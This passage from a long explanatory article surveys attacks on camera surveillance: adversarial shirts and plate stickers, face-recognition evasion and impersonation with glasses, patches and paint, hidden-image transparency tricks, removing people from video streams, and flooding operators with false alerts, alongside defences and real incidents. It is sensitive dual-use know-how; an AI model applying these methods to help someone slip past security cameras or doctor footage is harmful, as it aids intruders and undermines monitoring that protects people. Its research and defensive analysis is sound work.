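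This is better evidence than a single pass, because an independent witness saw the effect switch on and off. Still, two successes in two attempts give a lower bound of only 16% on the success rate, even if they count as separate trials. Koebler also held the shirt up instead of wearing it, as the KU Leuven team did with its cardboard square, so the test left out the folds and turns of a moving body. The screen also made the test easier, because anyone who sees the box flicker can shift the shirt until the box vanishes, and a person in the street doesn't have that feedback.

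Weckert ran a version of the open-source detector YOLO on his own camera. He started from a random pattern, measured how confident the detector was that it saw a person, and rotated, flipped or recoloured parts of the pattern to reduce that confidence. He calls this gradient ascent, but the trial and error he describes needs only the detector's scores.

Weckert made the shirt in response to the cameras that Berlin's police recently installed at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station. The police haven't said which detector they use, so Weckert says he can't claim the shirt works on their cameras. He claims only that it works on "the very public and famous YOLO algorithm", and even that may not hold for every version, because he plans a new pattern for each new one. An old pattern can still work on a newer version, as Cheng and colleagues' YOLOv5 patch did when it often hid people from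 YOLOv8. But a wearer can't tell which version a camera is running or when its operator last updated it.

### Plates, stickers and the law

Other people have attacked the plate instead of the car. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) describes a clear sticker by Benn Jordan, a YouTuber, that leaves the plate readable to people but confuses the software. The Blaze reports on another project, which puts a grey pattern on the frame around the plate. Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* covered clothes printed with imitation plates, which the designer Kate Rose introduced at an earlier Def Con. This false-object attack is meant to confuse plate readers with plates that don't exist. The idea is plausible, since the stolen Flock camera once cropped an American flag patch on a motorcycle's saddlebag as if it were a plate.

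Section 320.061 of the Florida Statutes forbids attaching any material on or around a licence plate that interferes with reading or recording it. This would cover a sticker or frame that defeats a camera, even if a police officer could still read the plate. Florida made knowing violations a misdemeanour in October 2025. California's Vehicle Code bans devices that impair the electronic reading of a plate, as well as their sale.

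These rules are about plates, so a body wrap that leaves the plate clear seems to fall outside their wording. The version that worked may still be illegal, because it covered the windows, and most states limit how dark the windows beside the driver may be.

The wrap could also make a driver easier to find. Flock lets police search for unusual decals and body details, so if the wrap fails at even one camera, police could search for the car by its distinctive pattern.

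### Selling the clothes

Swearingen launched a Kickstarter campaign with a $5,000 goal in the week of Def Con. By the end of August it had raised more than $130,000, according to the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. Backers can get neck gaiters, T-shirts, sweatshirts, stickers and patches, in runs of 50, each with a pattern generated for one person.

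Companies have sold this kind of clothing for years with little evidence that it works. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that when the Italian brand Cap_able advertised garments against face recognition, the vendor NtechLab replied that its software worked anyway. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that most adversarial clothing is "security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing. Sellers made similar claims for sprays and plastic license plate covers meant to defeat red-light cameras, but Los Angeles police tested them in the field and found that they did not work well, according to The Truth About Cars' *LAPD Test Finds License Plate Covers, Sprays Ineffective* (2010).

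A garment may stop working once operators add pictures of patterned clothes to a detector's training data. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet to prevent this, but that protection weakens once customers wear them, because the cameras still record video when the detector misses the wearer. Giving each garment its own pattern makes it harder for an operator to train against any particular one. However, a unique garment is a drawback for someone who wants to remain anonymous, because Flock lets police search footage by a description of a person's clothes.

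The case for such clothing rests on what camera networks can do. The ACLU (2025), a US civil liberties group, objects that Flock lets police search the movements of any vehicle nationwide and now analyses driving patterns for signs of suspicious behaviour. Swearingen began his project after hesitating to attend a protest because he feared cameras would add him to a list of participants. He accepts that cameras can help solve crimes and wants people to remain visible on video without the software attaching a name and time to them. Mistakes add to the concern. FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops* reports that in June 2026 police in Minnesota surrounded a motoring journalist's car after a Flock alert on its plate. A camouflage shirt would not have prevented the alert, and a better camera might not have either, because police traced it to an incomplete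 plate number in a national crime database.

One worry is that criminals will use the patterns. Swearingen answers that "they can already wear masks", which is a good reply for face recognition but a weaker one for person detection. A masked burglar who climbs into the storage yard still sets off the alert, but one whose shirt hides him from the detector doesn't, and the guard may not look at the video until the next morning.

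An unreliable shirt is also more useful to a burglar than to a protester, because the burglar may need to get past only one camera once, and can choose which, while the protester has to pass every camera on the route. If a garment hid its wearer from each of five cameras 61.7% of the time, independently, it would hide them from all five only about 9% of the time. Banning sales would do little to stop the burglar, however, because anyone who wants to make a pattern can already get the methods and the public detectors.

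Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, says people should take concerns about the cameras to their city council. Many have done so. According to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026), DeFlock, a group that opposes the cameras, has counted at least 100 cities that have switched off such cameras or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies.

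## Face recognition: escaping a match or matching someone else

A patterned shirt may hide its wearer from a person detector, but it leaves the face uncovered, and many camera systems detect faces directly. Face recognition software finds each face in the frame, computes its embedding, and raises an alert if that embedding is similar enough to one on the watchlist.

An attacker can attack each stage in a different way. They can keep the detector from finding the face, alter the face's appearance to change its embedding, or tamper with the photographs used to compute the stored embeddings.

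### Two aims and one threshold

Many systems measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Let s be this similarity, e(x′) the embedding of the altered face, w a stored embedding and τ the threshold. The two aims are:

escape: s(e(x′), w of the wearer) < τ

impersonation: s(e(x′), w of the target) ≥ τ

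Suppose the match threshold τ is 0.50, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. A woman on the watchlist normally scores 0.70 against her own photograph, or about 46 degrees. She escapes a match if a disguise turns her embedding another 14 degrees away from the photograph's, and many disguises might do that. Two strangers' embeddings are usually almost at right angles to each other, so to impersonate one chosen stranger she would have to turn hers about 30 degrees in one particular direction. Fewer disguises would probably do that, because an embedding has hundreds of dimensions and could turn in many other directions.

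In most experiments, escaping a match is easier than matching someone else. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that tested recognisers on digitally altered photographs. Against the winning recogniser, one attack method succeeded in 41% of escape attempts and 20% of impersonation attempts, and another in 14% and 6%. The organisers write that this pattern held for every team, but one of the four entries, which performed poorly even on unaltered faces, showed the reverse.

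### Keeping the detector from finding a face

CV Dazzle, a set of make-up and hair designs that the artist Adam Harvey began in 2010, attacked the first stage by targeting Viola-Jones, the most popular face detector of its time. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) notes that Harvey developed the designs by observing the detector manually, and that the results were conspicuous. Neural networks have since replaced Viola-Jones in many products, so the old designs are no guide to what works now.

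A newer attack uses two printed patches, each 5 by 6 centimetres, on the cheeks. In *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) aimed it at detectors whose parameters they didn't have. They pasted the current pattern into eight photographs of the wearer and ran three public face detectors on them. For each detector they computed a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to the "face" score, and they combined the three maps. The optimiser then changed the pattern to minimise

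L = (variation within the combined heat map) + γ · (roughness of the patch)

where γ sets the balance between the terms. Lowering the first term spreads the detectors' response over the whole picture, so that the face no longer stands out.

The patches hid the face in up to 97.5% of photographs taken at 60 centimetres. They also worked in demonstrations on the camera apps of four phones and a laptop, a payment app and a surveillance camera, while random patterns of the same size did not. The team filmed a wearer who moved and changed expression:

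| Distance | Frames filmed | Frames in which the detector found the face |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 575 | 3 (0.5%) |
| 60 cm | 645 | 11 (1.7%) |
| 90 cm | 352 | 19 (5.4%) |

Without patches, the detector found the face in all 647 frames of a comparison video. Even the few detections with patches matter, because a watchlist system may need only one usable picture. At 25 frames a second, a rate of 5.4% would mean more than one detection per second. The rate rose with distance, and the tests stopped at 90 centimetres, much closer than most street cameras are to the faces they film.

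### Glasses that changed the name

Sharif and colleagues used printed eyeglass frames in a white-box attack on the second stage. They trained two networks, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143, including three of the researchers, who then wore the glasses. These networks assigned each face to one of the known people, so the optimiser adjusted the probability of an identity instead of a similarity score. To impersonate someone, it raised that person's probability over a set of the wearer's photographs, and to escape recognition it lowered the wearer's own. Two further terms in the objective kept the pattern smooth and printable, as in the later patch from KU Leuven.

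The standard frames covered about 6.5% of the face image. Each wearer sat for 30 to 50 photographs per test, indoors, at a fixed distance and with a neutral expression. The last column counts an impersonation only if the probability assigned to the target also passed a threshold.

| Wearer | People known to the network | Escape | Impersonation target (chosen at random) | Target ranked first | Target also above threshold |
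|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| B | 10 | 97% | wearer C | 88% | 75% |
| C | 10 | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Every wearer could escape recognition, though wearer C needed larger frames to reach his 80% success rate because the standard ones never fooled the smaller network when he wore them. The researchers suspect that the network associated glasses with him, since he was the only person wearing glasses in its training pictures. Success at impersonation depended heavily on the target. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) later used a generative network to design the glasses and reported an average impersonation rate of about 70%, compared with 31% for earlier methods.

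These results were important in 2016, but they are weak evidence about police cameras. The attackers had the network's parameters, and the network could identify at most 143 people. Unless the researchers applied the threshold, the network had to choose one of those people, so a successful escape meant that it ranked someone else first, whereas a watchlist system can report no match.

### Painted faces against ten recognisers

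Researchers have since moved the patterns onto stickers, medical masks and 3D meshes that cover the face, according to *Face De-Identification* (2026). Others use computers to generate make-up. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) cites several such methods for protecting privacy, but make-up added to a stored photograph does not protect someone from a stranger's camera in the street.

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed patterns that people could paint on their own faces. They used only stripes or chevrons, optimised the colours, angle and width, and designed each pattern to work on any face. As in the escape objective, they minimised the cosine similarity between a person's embeddings. They tested the patterns first on pictures in which an image generator had added the face paint, then on 20 volunteers wearing real paint. The table shows how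 often ten recognisers, on average, still accepted two pictures of the same person as a match.

| Pattern | Generated pictures | Painted volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| best optimised chevrons | 26.2% | 80.2% |

The simulation greatly exaggerated the effect. With real paint, the chevrons prevented about one match in five, and a random pattern alone accounted for roughly a quarter of that loss. Results also varied widely between models. Two versions of FaceNet, an older convolutional network, accepted only 49% and 55% of the pairs, while three transformers accepted 91% to 94%. But two other convolutional networks, IResNet-18 and IResNet-100, accepted 97% and 95%, so the painted-face results don't support Borsukiewicz and colleagues' conclusion that transformers are significantly more robust than convolutional networks.

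The test conditions made recognition easier. Each volunteer's pictures were all taken on the same day, in good light, and the researchers set each threshold using unpainted photographs from that session. A street camera would compare a face with a photograph that might be years old. Several volunteers also reported that Apple's Face ID no longer unlocked their phones when their faces were painted. The researchers suggest that a strict threshold explains this, but they didn't measure how often it happened.

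Bold stripes across the face attract attention. The researchers concede that covering the face would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity, but they see the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive.

### Cloaked photographs

Fawkes, a free tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2020, slightly alters a user's photographs before they are posted online, moving their embeddings towards another person's. If a company collects these pictures to train a recogniser, the software learns to associate the user's name with the wrong facial features. It should then fail to match an unaltered picture of the user taken later in the street.

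Fawkes protects people less if the company also has unaltered photographs of them. In 2021 Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues pointed out that a company can keep the cloaked pictures and wait for a recogniser that the old cloak doesn't fool, while people can't update pictures that others have already copied. Fawkes is of little use against a police watchlist built from custody photographs, because the people in them had no chance to cloak them.

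### Anyone on the list, or one chosen person

Suppose a recogniser wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. The chance that a passer-by matches one chosen person is then 0.001%. But the software compares each face with the whole watchlist. With 10,000 names, and treating the comparisons as independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

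so about 9.5% of innocent passers-by would match somebody.

An attacker who wants to match anyone on the list benefits from the same arithmetic. If strangers' similarity scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, and one in 100,000 reaches the threshold of 0.50, the closest of 10,000 listed people typically scores about 0.45. The attacker then has to raise the score by 0.05, compared with 0.50 for an average stranger. However, they would have to know who is on the list to aim at that closest person.

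The operator can raise the threshold, but this also causes the system to miss more of the people it is looking for. In the same invented system, let listed people score 0.70 on average against their own photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and let make-up lower the average to 0.60:

| Threshold | Strangers who match somebody | Listed people missed | Listed people missed with make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
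| 0.50 | 9.5% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 0.60 | 0.15% | 16% | 50% |

The stricter setting protects bystanders and makes impersonation harder, but it also makes it easier to escape a match. In the experiments, a threshold cut wearer A's success as Milla Jovovich from 88% to 48%, though it did not change his success as John Malkovich. If the researchers' explanation is right, the reports about Face ID illustrate the drawback of the stricter setting.

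### What London's figures show

According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), deployments of live face recognition in London between September 2024 and September 2025 led to 962 arrests. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* cites the force's annual report, which also records more than three million faces scanned and ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%.

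That is about one false alert for every 300,000 faces, far fewer than in the invented example. On a list of 10,000 names, that would be one false match in about 3 billion comparisons. The error rate is much higher as a share of alerts. The local news site South West Londoner reports that 0.56% of alerts were false in 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020. If the 0.56% rate applied to the year of the annual report, ten false alerts would mean about 1,800 alerts in total.

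The share of alerts that are false depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The system raised one alert, and it was false. The rate of false alerts per face scanned was no worse than the Metropolitan Police's, even though the share of alerts that were false was 100%. The count doesn't show whether nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras or the system missed them. The Metropolitan Police's figures also don't show how many wanted people the cameras failed to recognise, with or without a disguise.

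Missed matches harm the operator and anyone the wanted person goes on to hurt, while false matches harm bystanders. The Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson after a false match. South West Londoner reports that he spent 30 minutes with officers who demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, even though he had shown them several identity documents. He challenged the force in court and lost in 2026. Deliberate impersonation can also harm the person impersonated, because the log then records them somewhere they have never been.

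Eight of the ten people in the annual report's false alerts were black. The BBC quotes the force as saying that the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the faces scanned belonged to black people. If the share was half, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and if it was 30%, about 0.2% of the time. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of any bias, but they don't rule one out.

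### Frames, filters and officers

Checking several frames makes escape harder. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022) cites a test of adversarial glasses in which the least successful attempt made the recogniser misidentify the wearer in 81% of video frames. If the recogniser was right in the other 19% and the frames were independent, it would have an 88% chance of identifying the wearer at least once in ten frames. Errors cluster in real video, so the true chance is probably lower.

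Alerting on any single match also gives each stranger more chances to be matched to someone by accident. Requiring several matches in a row reduces that risk and makes impersonation harder. Wearer A, whose impersonation worked in 48% of pictures, would succeed three times in a row about 11% of the time if each attempt were independent. But the rule also makes it easier to escape a match, and it wouldn't have stopped the impersonations that worked in every picture.

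Software can also look for signs of an attack. In the 2025 competition, the best entry missed 0.19% of altered photographs, but it also flagged 3.5% of unaltered ones. Checking three million faces would produce about 104,000 false warnings. Another entry would have produced about 13,000, but it missed 8.7% of the attacks. The competition used visa-quality photographs and purely digital attacks, so it did not test glasses or face paint.

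The hardest attack to detect was a grid of black lines over the face, which resembles a physical disguise more than faint noise does. The grid also defeated the recognisers. The winning recogniser blurred each picture before computing the embedding and held up well against one kind of faint noise, but 71% of escape attempts using the grid still succeeded against it. The competition didn't test the same recogniser without the blur, so it is unclear how much the blur contributed.

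A presentation attack is anything shown to a camera to mislead it, such as a photograph or mask. Sharif and colleagues report that liveness checks, which look for signs of a real person, can stop most attacks that use printed photographs or 3D masks. Depth sensing also helps: Ma and colleagues' cheek patches stopped three phones from unlocking but failed against an iPhone, which projects infrared dots to measure the shape of the face. According to Borsukiewicz and colleagues, some 3D-printed meshes can pass anti-spoofing tests, so neither check is complete protection. Depth sensors of this kind also work only at about arm's length, so they can't check faces across a street.

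The last check is an officer who compares the two pictures before stopping anyone. Of the ten people wrongly flagged in London, officers left four alone and spoke briefly to six, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. An officer would also dismiss the match between the 41-year-old man and Milla Jovovich. Review works less well when the stranger looks like the wanted person, and Thompson's case shows that officers may trust the match over a person's documents. Like the guard's review of clips, an officer's review also misses people who escape a match.

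Review also depends on training. The UK's data protection regulator rated the Metropolitan Police's safeguards "reasonable" overall, but found that the force did not refresh its live face recognition training or officially record who had completed it, as Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports.

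## Adding and removing objects in the video, and flooding operators with false alarms

A guard who reviews an alert usually assumes that the picture on the screen is the one the software analysed, and that it matches what the camera saw. An attacker can make either assumption false by altering the image file or video stream after the camera records the scene. Most of these attacks don't require patterned clothing, but the attacker must submit a doctored file or break into the equipment between the camera and the detector. An attacker can also leave the real people in the picture and add false ones, so that staff spend their time on false alarms.

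### One file, two pictures

Some image formats, such as PNG, store red, green and blue values for each pixel, plus a transparency value called alpha, which runs from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (fully opaque). Image viewers use alpha to blend each pixel with a background, which is white in most web browsers. Image-recognition software usually ignores alpha and analyses only the colours. In *AlphaDog* (2025), Xia and Chen used this difference to make files in which people see one picture and the software analyses another.

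For a grey pixel, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the viewing program computes

visible brightness = A × stored brightness + (1 − A) × background brightness

where A is the alpha value. Suppose the stored brightness is 0.1, which is almost black, and the attacker wants people to see a light grey of 0.7 on a white background. Solving for A gives (1 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.33. The person sees 0.7 and the software gets 0.1. Doing this for every pixel hides one whole picture behind another. It takes about 13 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop, and Xia and Chen call it a "no-box" attack because the attacker needs neither the model's parameters nor its answers.

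The formula also limits the attack. Alpha can't exceed 1, so on a white background the hidden picture has to be darker than the visible one at every pixel. Alpha also acts on red, green and blue equally, so it can change a pixel's brightness but not its hue, and the method works only on grey pictures and grey areas of colour pictures. Many surveillance cameras switch to greyscale at night, so the method still applies to plenty of footage. In one demonstration, people saw a speed-limit sign reading 20 while ChatGPT read it as 75. In another, Amazon's Rekognition service identified a portrait of Joe Biden as Barack Obama with 99.9% confidence.

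Xia and Chen made 6,500 such images and examined 100 recognition systems: 80 open-source models and 20 cloud services. They found that 98 of the systems discard the alpha values. The other two, both from Google, first blend the picture with a plain black or white background, so the researchers made separate images for them. They report a success rate of 100%, which means that the hidden picture always reached the model, though the model could still misread it.

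Twenty volunteers recognised the visible pictures and noticed nothing odd. However, the illusion depends on the viewing program's background. Windows 10 Photos uses a dark grey of brightness 0.25, where the example pixel would appear at 0.20 instead of 0.70. Xia and Chen keep the hidden picture very dark so that it doesn't show through on such backgrounds, but the visible picture still changes.

### The same trick in video

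*Can You Trust What You See?* (Yi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to video as α-Cloak. Most video players use a black background, so the second term of the formula disappears and the visible brightness is A times the stored brightness. The hidden video therefore has to be the brighter one. A guard might see someone crossing a yard while the detector analyses footage of an empty yard, or the other way round.

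The team combined pairs of street scenes filmed from a car and ran five detectors, including YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN, on the results. For each combined video, it compared the detector's boxes with the correct boxes for 21 candidate videos and counted a success if the hidden video was the closest match. By this unusual measure, the team again reports a 100% success rate. On average, the detectors' boxes overlapped the hidden video's boxes by 44% and the visible video's by 8%. The detectors clearly analysed the hidden scene, but the success rate doesn't measure what share of its cars and pedestrians they found.

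Results for Open-VCLIP, a model that matches videos with text labels, show that a model can receive the hidden picture without recognising it. Over 6,660 combined videos of human activities, the model ranked the hidden activity first in 71.6% of cases and among its top five in 90.7%. It ranked the visible activity first in only 0.06%. The paper claims complete success "across all scenarios", which doesn't fit these figures, and its text wrongly gives the top-five result as the top-one result. The failures may be ordinary mistakes by the model, but this can't be checked because Yi and colleagues report no score for the hidden videos on their own. They also tried Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which described the hidden scene in the three published examples.

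### Formats and processing steps that stop it

The attack needs a file format that can store alpha values, which rules out JPEG for images and, according to Yi and colleagues, MP4, AVI and WMV for video. Apple ProRes 4444, HEVC and WebM can store them. Among image formats, PNG worked on every system that Xia and Chen tested, while support for TIFF, WebP and GIF varied and most of the open-source software rejected SVG. A camera records an opaque scene, so its live stream doesn't need transparency. The attack is a greater concern where a monitoring system accepts files from outside, such as clips that witnesses upload to the police.

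Discarding transparency is a defence or the cause of the problem, depending on where it happens:

| Handling of an uploaded file | Can people and software get different pictures? |
|---|---|
| the detector's software discards alpha, the player blends it | yes |
| both blend, with different background colours | yes |
| both blend, with the same background colour | no |
| the system converts the file to an opaque one on arrival and uses only that copy | no |

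Yi and colleagues suggest blending each frame with black before the detector analyses it. This works if the guard's player also uses black, but some players use grey or white. Converting the file once, on arrival, avoids having to match the player's colour. Depending on the conversion, the guard may then see the hidden picture, but either way will see the same picture that the detector analyses. The original file should stay in storage as evidence of the attempt.

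Xia and Chen also built a check for suspicious files. It compares the brightness values of the stored picture with those of the blended picture on 256 possible backgrounds, and raises a warning if the two sets barely overlap. The check correctly sorted 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 attack images. Xia and Chen argue that an attacker can't evade it, because more overlap would make the hidden picture visible to people. Their argument depends on a person looking at the file, which may not happen in a large archive.

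### Removing a person from the video

A transparency attack leaves the intruder visible to anyone who watches the clip. Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, describe an attack that removes people from the picture altogether, so that the detector and the guard both see an empty scene. It works in four stages:

1. An object detector finds the people in the current frame and draws a box around each.
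2. The software searches backwards for the latest frame in which the area inside that box was empty.
3. It copies the empty background over the person and blends the edges, choosing the width of the blend that leaves the least visible seam.
4. It repeats this for every person and passes the altered frame on.

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the operator's detector, but does need to alter the video before the detector processes it. Hasan and colleagues assume the attacker has unauthorised access to the stream, or to the small computer near the camera that analyses it. The camera also has to be fixed, because the method copies background from the same place in earlier frames. If someone has been standing in one spot since the recording began, the method can't remove them because it has no empty background to copy.

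The team tested the attack on 28 videos of a road junction in Clemson, South Carolina. With YOLO26 as the detector, all pedestrians vanished from 94.5% of the attacked frames at a resolution of 1280 × 720 pixels and from 89.0% at full HD. The rate was lower at full HD partly because the detector found more people there, including some with no clean background available. With Faster R-CNN, the rates were between 71% and 75%. That detector often reported people where there were none, and replacing one piece of empty road with another didn't prevent these false detections.

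These rates exclude frames in which the detector had found nobody and frames with no clean background to copy. The experiments also seem to have used the same detector to choose what to remove and to check the result. If so, they don't show whether a different detector would have found people the attacker's detector missed.

The attack took between 0.074 and 0.172 seconds per frame on a data-centre graphics processor far more powerful than a typical roadside computer. Even the fastest version could process only about 13 frames a second, roughly half the rate needed for video at 25 frames a second. A sudden drop in frame rate or a new delay might reveal the attack. The test frames were two seconds apart, so the study doesn't show whether the patched areas would flicker in continuous video.

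To check for signs of tampering, Hasan and colleagues first compared whole original frames with their altered versions and found a similarity above 0.996, where 1 means identical. This is weak evidence about the repair because most of each frame was unchanged. They then ran three public tools for detecting manipulated images. All three were about 50% accurate, no better than chance, and two labelled nearly everything as manipulated, including the originals. None of the tools had been trained on this kind of edit. Hasan and colleagues suggest that visual inspection may not be enough to catch the altered frames, but they didn't show them to any viewers.

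### Signed and encrypted video

Looking for visual traces is a weak defence if the attacker edits well. A digital signature can reveal edits that leave no visible trace. The camera computes a short fingerprint of each group of frames and signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the frames came from that camera and haven't changed since they were signed. Altering a single pixel changes the fingerprint, so the check fails.

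The signature also has to cover the time and order of the frames. Otherwise an attacker could replay last night's footage of an empty yard with its valid signatures. The monitoring system has to check the signature before running the detector. If staff verify signatures only when they export a clip for court, they will find out about the intruder long after the break-in.

Encrypting the stream makes it unreadable to someone who taps the network between the camera and the control room. It doesn't help if the attacker controls the computer that runs the detector, because that computer has to decrypt the video first. The attacker could also disable a signature check on that computer. A separate check in the control room would still work, because the edited frames wouldn't match the camera's signature. Neither encryption nor signature checks help if the attacker controls the camera and therefore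 its secret key.

Hasan and colleagues leave cryptographic protection of the frames to future work. They also propose checking the video against other sensors, which could reveal a person removed from the camera feed. Signing the frames would not defend against patches and posters, because these are physically in the scene and the video of them is authentic.

### People who aren't there

A false-object attack can produce many false detections by defeating non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. Suppose this step discards any box whose overlap with a more confident one exceeds 0.5. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels whose centres are 20 pixels apart horizontally share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover, an overlap of 0.67, so the detector keeps only one. If both shrink to 20 by 20 pixels with the same centres, they no longer overlap and the detector keeps both.

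Wang, Li and colleagues built an attack on this principle (*Daedalus*, 2019). It changes the image to raise the confidence of the bounding boxes and reduce the overlap between them (*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection*, 2024). In the experiments, 99.9% of the reported detections were false and the detector's mean average precision fell to 0. The team also demonstrated the attack with printed posters, so it doesn't always require access to the video.

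A guard who saw a screen covered in tiny boxes would know at once that something was wrong, but one believable false detection of a person beside the fence would be harder to recognise as an attack. If a fixed poster caused the false detection, the guard would soon learn to ignore it, or might set the software to ignore that part of the picture, and either response would create a blind spot where the attacker wanted one.

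Other attacks use false boxes to slow the system down. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) overloaded the duplicate-removal step with phantom objects while preserving the real detections, which makes the attack harder to notice. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a later attack, Groundswell, raised the number of candidate boxes on a small version of YOLOv5 from 101 to about 19,000. If the software compared every pair of boxes, it would make 180 million comparisons instead of about 5,000. The survey also describes an attack that produced ghost objects on the Google Vision API without prior knowledge of the model.

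Some newer detectors don't need a duplicate-removal step. *TrackFlood* (2026) shows that the overload then moves to the tracker, which has to process the false boxes and may start false paths from them. The attack is white-box and changes the video's pixels between the camera and the software. Here too, filtering out irrelevant labels, such as "chair" and "umbrella", would remove some of the false boxes.

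### Twelve hundred extra alerts

Suppose an operator has 500 cameras, each of which raises 0.2 false alerts a day. Staff then have 100 false alerts to review every day, or about 50 in any 12 hours. An attacker makes 20 of the cameras raise 5 false alerts an hour for 12 hours:

20 × 5 × 12 = 1,200 extra alerts

Only 4% of the cameras are under attack, but the number of alerts in those 12 hours rises from 50 to 1,250. The effect on the staff depends on how long a review takes:

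| Time per review | Work in 12 hours, normally | Work in 12 hours, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 30 seconds | 25 minutes | 10.4 hours |
| 2 minutes | 1.7 hours | 41.7 hours |

At 30 seconds per review, a single guard could just keep up by spending 87% of the time reviewing alerts and taking no breaks. Alerts arrive irregularly, so each would wait about 100 seconds on average before the guard opened it, compared with half a second on a normal night. At 35 seconds per review, the guard would fall behind and could not catch up until the attack stopped. At two minutes, the operator would need four guards instead of one.

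The flood also makes a real alert harder to recognise. If one intruder climbs the fence during those 12 hours, one alert in 51 is real on a normal night, compared with one in 1,251 under attack. People tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, and a guard who has just dismissed 300 false alarms has good reason to expect the next alert to be false too.

### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

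Staff can also dismiss a false alert too slowly, or without everyone noticing. On 20 October 2025, armed police in Baltimore County, Maryland, detained four teenagers after a camera system made by Omnilert mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. The system had flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was waiting for a lift home after football practice. Nobody had attacked the system, so the case shows how much harm a single ordinary false alert can do.

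Omnilert's own staff looked at the picture first and forwarded the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline of what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | the system sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | two school safety officials and a police official review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | the principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
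| 7:23 pm | the first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

The principal didn't know the alert had been cancelled. According to The Banner, a local news outlet, the state's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture on a phone, where the second text cancelling the alert was easy to overlook, and that this was probably why the principal missed it. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department.

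At least six police cars came. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the students to kneel, then handcuffed and searched them, according to the complaint the four filed in November 2026, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The complaint also puts the system's confidence in the detection at 90%. No court has ruled on the allegations. Omnilert has apologised to the students, and says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

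It isn't clear what the software reacted to. The company blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand triggered the alert. The inspector general found no racial bias in the alert. Allen's grandfather disputes that finding and doubts that the principal would have called the police if the students, who are all black, had been white.

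The county's schools have 9,500 cameras connected to the system, which has sent thousands of alerts since 2023. Fewer than 1% of the alerts required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* presents this as a finding that 99% were false positives, which goes too far, since staff may have had good reason to check some alerts that didn't need the police. The students' lawyer claims the county gets 12 false positives a day. That would be about one for every 790 cameras, far fewer than in the invented example. But a gun alert can bring armed officers within minutes, so an attacker could do harm with fewer than 1,200 false ones.

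### Limiting alerts and testing reviewers

A higher detection threshold would reduce false alerts, but the system would miss more weapons, and it already misses some. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the same system failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly school shooting in January 2025.

Another option is to limit how many alerts each camera may raise. With a limit of two an hour, the 20 attacked cameras would produce 480 extra alerts instead of 1,200. But if the system drops the rest, an intruder who arrives after the second false alert goes unreported. *TrackFlood* found a similar weakness in its own defence, a cap on how many detections the tracker accepts. The cap limits the workload, but an attacker who knows about it could try to give the phantoms higher confidence scores than the real objects, so that the tracker leaves out the real ones.

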